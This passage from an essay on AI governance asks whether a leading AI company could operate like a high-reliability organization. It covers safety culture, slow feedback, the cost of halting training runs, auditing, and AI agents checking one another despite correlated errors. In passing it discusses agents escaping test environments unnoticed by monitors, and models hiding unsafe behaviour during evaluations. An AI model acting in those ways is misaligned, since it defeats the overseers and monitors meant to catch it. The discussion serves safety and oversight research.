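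AI companies even have some advantages over a navy. They can record every action an agent takes, return to an earlier version of a program, and repeat a failed test thousands of times to find the cause, which a navy cannot do with an aircraft crash.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the example has limits. An error budget permits some failure, and no company would want to permit dangerous training runs. Managers also accept the budget because a reliable service is good for business in the long run. Where safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests, Kroll and colleagues think that regulation or other outside pressure has to impose the commitment. Their precedent is therefore strongest for errors of execution that would hurt the company.

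### Agreed goals

A company can't decide beforehand which alarms should stop work unless its members roughly agree on what they are afraid of. David Manheim, who studies AI risk and policy, argues that a safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, and that the AI field lacks it. AI developers took many of their norms from universities, where few researchers think about the dangers of their own work, and from start-ups that value speed. Manheim believes that a culture can transform an industry, but he notes that cultures are hard to change once established.

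Even people who want AI companies to learn from high-reliability organizations disagree about which dangers matter most. Raymond Arnold, who wrote the forum notes *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, was worried about future systems that might escape human control. Kroll and colleagues consider such scenarios speculative and a distraction from the harm existing systems do to people. If they worked at the same company, they might agree on how to run a review but disagree about whether a strange test result justified stopping.

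A single leader could reduce this problem by hiring people who share its view of the risks, and central command would help it impose one set of priorities. But people hired because they agree may also overlook the same things. Arnold sees a related difficulty with deference to expertise, because the most capable designers of AI systems may not be those most inclined to think about how the systems could go wrong. He later argued that a company's leaders and best researchers have to believe in the danger themselves. He also warned that staff learn to ignore safety rules that seem stricter than the danger warrants, as he had heard some biologists do.

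### Quick feedback

Arnold's main reservation about the original cases is that, unlike AI research, they involve repeating roughly the same tasks, and a mistake is likely to cause an accident soon. He suggested that designing new aircraft might be a closer parallel than operating them daily, since new designs seemed mostly to work.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how slow feedback can be in aircraft design too. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in rare situations. During development, the company gave the software more power and let it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. The clearest feedback came from two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, after which regulators grounded the aircraft.

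A leading AI actor would get quick feedback on some errors. For example, an agent that leaves its test environment produces network traffic that a monitor can detect within minutes. Feedback would be much slower if a model behaved well until people had given it control of something important. Manheim adds that people take a risk more seriously when they meet it often or would suffer from it themselves, whereas many AI risks are rare, lie in the future and would mostly harm others. An aircraft carrier's deck crew, by contrast, is in constant personal danger from propellers and jet engines a few yards away.

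Companies can create some of the missing feedback. Kroll and colleagues recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. They also describe chaos engineering, in which operators deliberately break parts of a running service to see whether it recovers. An AI company could secretly plant a misbehaving agent among thousands of normal ones and time how long the on-call staff take to stop it. But such drills only test for failures that somebody has thought of.

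### Well-understood technology

A leading AI company could not simply copy the reactor operators' rule of shutting down in any unanalysed condition. Much of what a model does will be new if it is more capable than any before it, so the rule would stop nearly every important training run. The company would first have to define normal behaviour, which is difficult when it is trying to create abilities that no earlier model had.

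A model may also behave differently because somebody is testing it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, identifies this as a problem that high-reliability engineering largely does not face. A reactor's pressure gauge may be faulty, but its reading doesn't depend on whether an inspector is watching. An advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so a clean result could be misleading. Aviation engineers aim to keep catastrophic failures to no more than one per billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose a similar limit for AI, because nobody has the accident statistics or the stable conditions needed to calculate one.

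Independent checking could make up for some of this ignorance, but it seems to be rare. Navaie examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could plausibly be as high as 28%, and only Navaie coded the papers. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations, which suggests that researchers know their results are uncertain.

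### What a secure lead is worth

The strongest argument for a single AI leader is that it would have more slack, meaning spare time and resources. A lack of slack has contributed to many accidents. Kroll and colleagues cite the submarine USS Scorpion, which was lost after the Navy left safety-critical work out of its overhaul to return it to service sooner. A company that is far ahead has less reason to skip safety work to save time.

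Suppose an engineer at an AI company raises an alarm just before a large training run. She has found signs that the monitors would miss agents that break out of their test environment. Let *p* be the chance that she is right, *L* the loss if she is right and the run goes ahead, and *C* the cost of a delay. If halting would prevent the loss, it is the right choice when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose *p* is 2% and *L* is $20 billion, so going ahead carries an expected loss of $400 million. Investigating takes two weeks and costs $50 million in idle computers and staff. The delay might also let a rival overtake the company, which values its lead at $10 billion.

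| Company's position | Chance that the delay costs it the lead | Total cost of delay | Halting is right if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ahead | 0.1% | $60 million | 0.3% |
| Six months ahead | 2% | $250 million | 1.25% |
| A few weeks ahead | 10% | $1.05 billion | 5.25% |

A company that is six months or two years ahead should halt. If a rival is only a few weeks behind, the company should, by its own reckoning, go ahead, even though the engineer's evidence is the same. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Stafford and colleagues model technology races and also find that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. They add that spending on safety can increase the risk if it encourages companies to deploy immature systems sooner.

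However, the calculation holds only if the company counts the whole loss. If nine-tenths of the harm would fall on other people and the company ignores it, *L* falls to $2 billion and all three thresholds rise tenfold. The company then counts an expected loss of only $40 million, so it would start the run even if it were two years ahead. A secure lead makes stopping cheaper, but it doesn't make the company count harm to outsiders. Liability laws or a regulator might do that, with or without a lead.

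Halting also uses up the company's lead. If each alarm has a 2% chance of being right, the company will on average halt 50 times to prevent one disaster. At two weeks each, those halts take 100 weeks, nearly the whole two-year lead. Preventing a $20 billion loss would still be worth the direct cost of $2.5 billion, but the company would become less willing to halt as its rivals caught up. If it could check an alarm in two days, the same 50 halts would take 100 days. An AI leader therefore has good reason to invest in quick ways to check alarms, like the photographs that NASA's engineers wanted.

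The people making the decision also have to estimate *p*, and those who want to proceed can usually find reasons for a lower estimate. They can also raise *C* by arguing that a rival is close behind and would be more reckless. This may be true, but they would have a motive to believe it. Agreeing in advance on which findings stop a run, as with an error budget, leaves less room to adjust the estimates.

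Barkett and colleagues argue that competition has already shifted the burden of proof in AI companies onto people who urge caution. They concede that the evidence is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that a company that is learning should revise its safety policies when it discovers something about safety, while a drifting company's revisions should follow events in the competition and become more permissive. A leader with a secure position would face fewer such events, though a long run without accidents could still make it complacent.

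It isn't clear that a secure lead is achievable. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, citing Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, concluded that key ideas would leak even from an AI project with comparable security, and that rivals would stay close behind. A leader could respond with stricter secrecy, but Hatz also reports a warning by Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts at international control of the atomic bomb, that secrecy can badly damage an organization's deliberation. So in protecting the lead that would let it halt with little loss, the leader might cut off the discussions it needs to decide when to halt.

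A leader may also lack the time to develop good habits after it gets ahead. Arnold used one hospital group's nine-year record to estimate roughly the minimum time an organization might need to become highly reliable, but doubted that the figures justified this. The hospital evidence is weak, but it gives no reason to expect such a change within a few months. An organization that hoped to use a two-year lead safely would probably have to build most of the habits beforehand, while its rivals were still close and it had more to lose by stopping.

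### Outside watchers

A large lead would make outside checking harder. Barkett and colleagues note that people learn to evaluate the most advanced AI systems mainly by building them, so the expertise accumulates inside the companies. The further one company gets ahead, the fewer outsiders will understand what it is doing. Nuclear plants can borrow experienced reviewers from one another because they run similar reactors, but an AI leader would have no equals to borrow from and would be reluctant to show its designs to companies trying to catch up.

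Outsiders may then come to rely on the leader's own staff. For the 737 MAX, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who don't depend on the developer for money or access and who can publish what they find.

Few people are currently qualified to audit AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the shortage an immediate concern but notes that demand for product testing eventually produced competent private laboratories. It also recommends that auditors judge whether a company actively looks for hidden weaknesses, as well as reading its safety policies. A government could create demand for auditors by requiring audits, but it would have to do so early, because auditors need years of practice and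 a leader that is already far ahead has more power to refuse to be audited.

A lead therefore gives the organization more time to stop, but leaves fewer outsiders who can tell it that it should. A coalition of companies might do better than a single company because its members could review one another while sharing the lead, but they would find it harder to act as a unit.

### When the frontline consists of AI agents

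In high-reliability organizations, the people doing the work are also the first to watch for problems. As AI agents take over more of an AI company's work, they could take over this role too, and there are reasons to think they would do it well. An agent has no career to protect, so a company could train it to report its own mistakes without having to overcome a fear of punishment. It can take part in thousands of drills and watch a log all night. If one agent proves good at spotting problems, the company can run a thousand copies of it.

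People would struggle to supervise so much activity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers come to trust automated results too much and tire of repeated requests for approval, until they approve by reflex. They may also lose the skills needed to notice a mistake. A company will therefore be tempted to have agents check other agents.

Those checks are worth much less if the agents make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. In one test, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. For 349 models answering mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were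 more likely to give the same wrong answer. So were more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are tempting, perhaps to people as well. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by comparing each pair of models with how the other models did on the same questions. Across 38 models, shared failure was still more common than chance would predict. The tendency to fail together was about half as strong among the pairs whose writing differed most in its underlying patterns as among the most similar pairs. A leading AI company could therefore reduce the problem by using dissimilar models, but if it were far ahead of everyone else, only its own models would be at the highest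 level of ability.

Copies of one model are presumably the worst case. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), if the errors of such copies have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them provides at most two independent opinions. The usual statistical formula for the number of independent opinions from *k* reviewers is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation. Ten reviewers then count as 1.8 and a thousand as just under 2. Adding reviewers soon stops helping, as it does with listeners on a carrier's communication channel.

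Copies of a model do not behave identically, so asking again has some value. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the findings of reviewers using the same model overlapped by only 52%. But agreement among copies is poor evidence that they are right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed difficult science questions, with up to 50 answers to each from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

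These studies mostly used exam questions, and answering those is very different from noticing that a colleague is about to do something dangerous. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) came closer with an experiment on code review, in which ten recent models judged matched pairs of correct and incorrect programs. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the incorrect programs. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each model judged both programs correctly in only 4% to 19% of the pairs. The models might have done better with more information about what the programs were for. Without it, a company relying on them would have had to choose between missing most errors and stopping constantly for false alarms.

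How the company combines its agents' opinions also matters. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) presents a system in which agents vote on each step, and claims that the system follows all five high-reliability principles. It counts the vote as deference to expertise, although a majority can overrule the one agent that understands the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that voting can discard correct answers. At least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

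Some companies may plan to call in a person only when their agents disagree. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) points out that such a system fails completely when the agents share an error, because nobody gets an alert. A safer design would also send people a random sample of the cases on which every agent agreed. Reviewing that sample would take up some of the time that the agents were supposed to save.

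Using agents also changes what happens when the leader's aims are wrong. A company that depends on human staff needs enough of them to go along with its plans. The employees who signed the open letter in July 2026 could not change their companies' course, but they could speak publicly or resign. A leader whose frontline was mostly agents it had trained would depend much less on anyone's consent. It could train the agents to refuse certain orders, but it would decide which ones.
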